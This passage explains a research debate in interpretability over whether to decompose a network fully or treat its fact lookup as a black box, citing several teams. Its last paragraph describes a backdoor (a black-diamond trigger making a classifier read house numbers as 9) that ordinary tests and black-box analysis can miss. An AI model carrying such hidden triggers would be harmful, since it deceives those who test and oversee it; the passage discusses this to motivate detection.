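Researchers disagree about whether to aim for a complete account of how a network works. The Google DeepMind team took its failure with the athletes as evidence against that goal. It recommended treating the lookup of facts as a black box and studying how later layers use the results, because it expected most of the interesting computation to happen there. Lindsey and colleagues expected in 2025 that a complete account would need an astronomical number of transcoder features, but they still proposed replacing the layer, using a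 different kind of part.

In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues took the more ambitious approach of decomposing all the weight matrices of a small language model. They considered their method nearly ready for more important models. Vigouroux and Sharkey object that decomposing every matrix of a large model would take too much compute, and they settle for decomposing the parts that matter for chosen inputs.

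The disagreement depends partly on whether the details of the lookup table matter. A researcher who wants to know how a model plans or reasons may only need to know that certain layers supply facts. But a backdoor, such as the black diamond that made a classifier read house numbers as 9, is also an arbitrary association. Ordinary test data may not reveal it, and someone who treats the lookup as a black box could easily miss it. A complete description would include the backdoor, but a person would still have to find it among millions of harmless entries.
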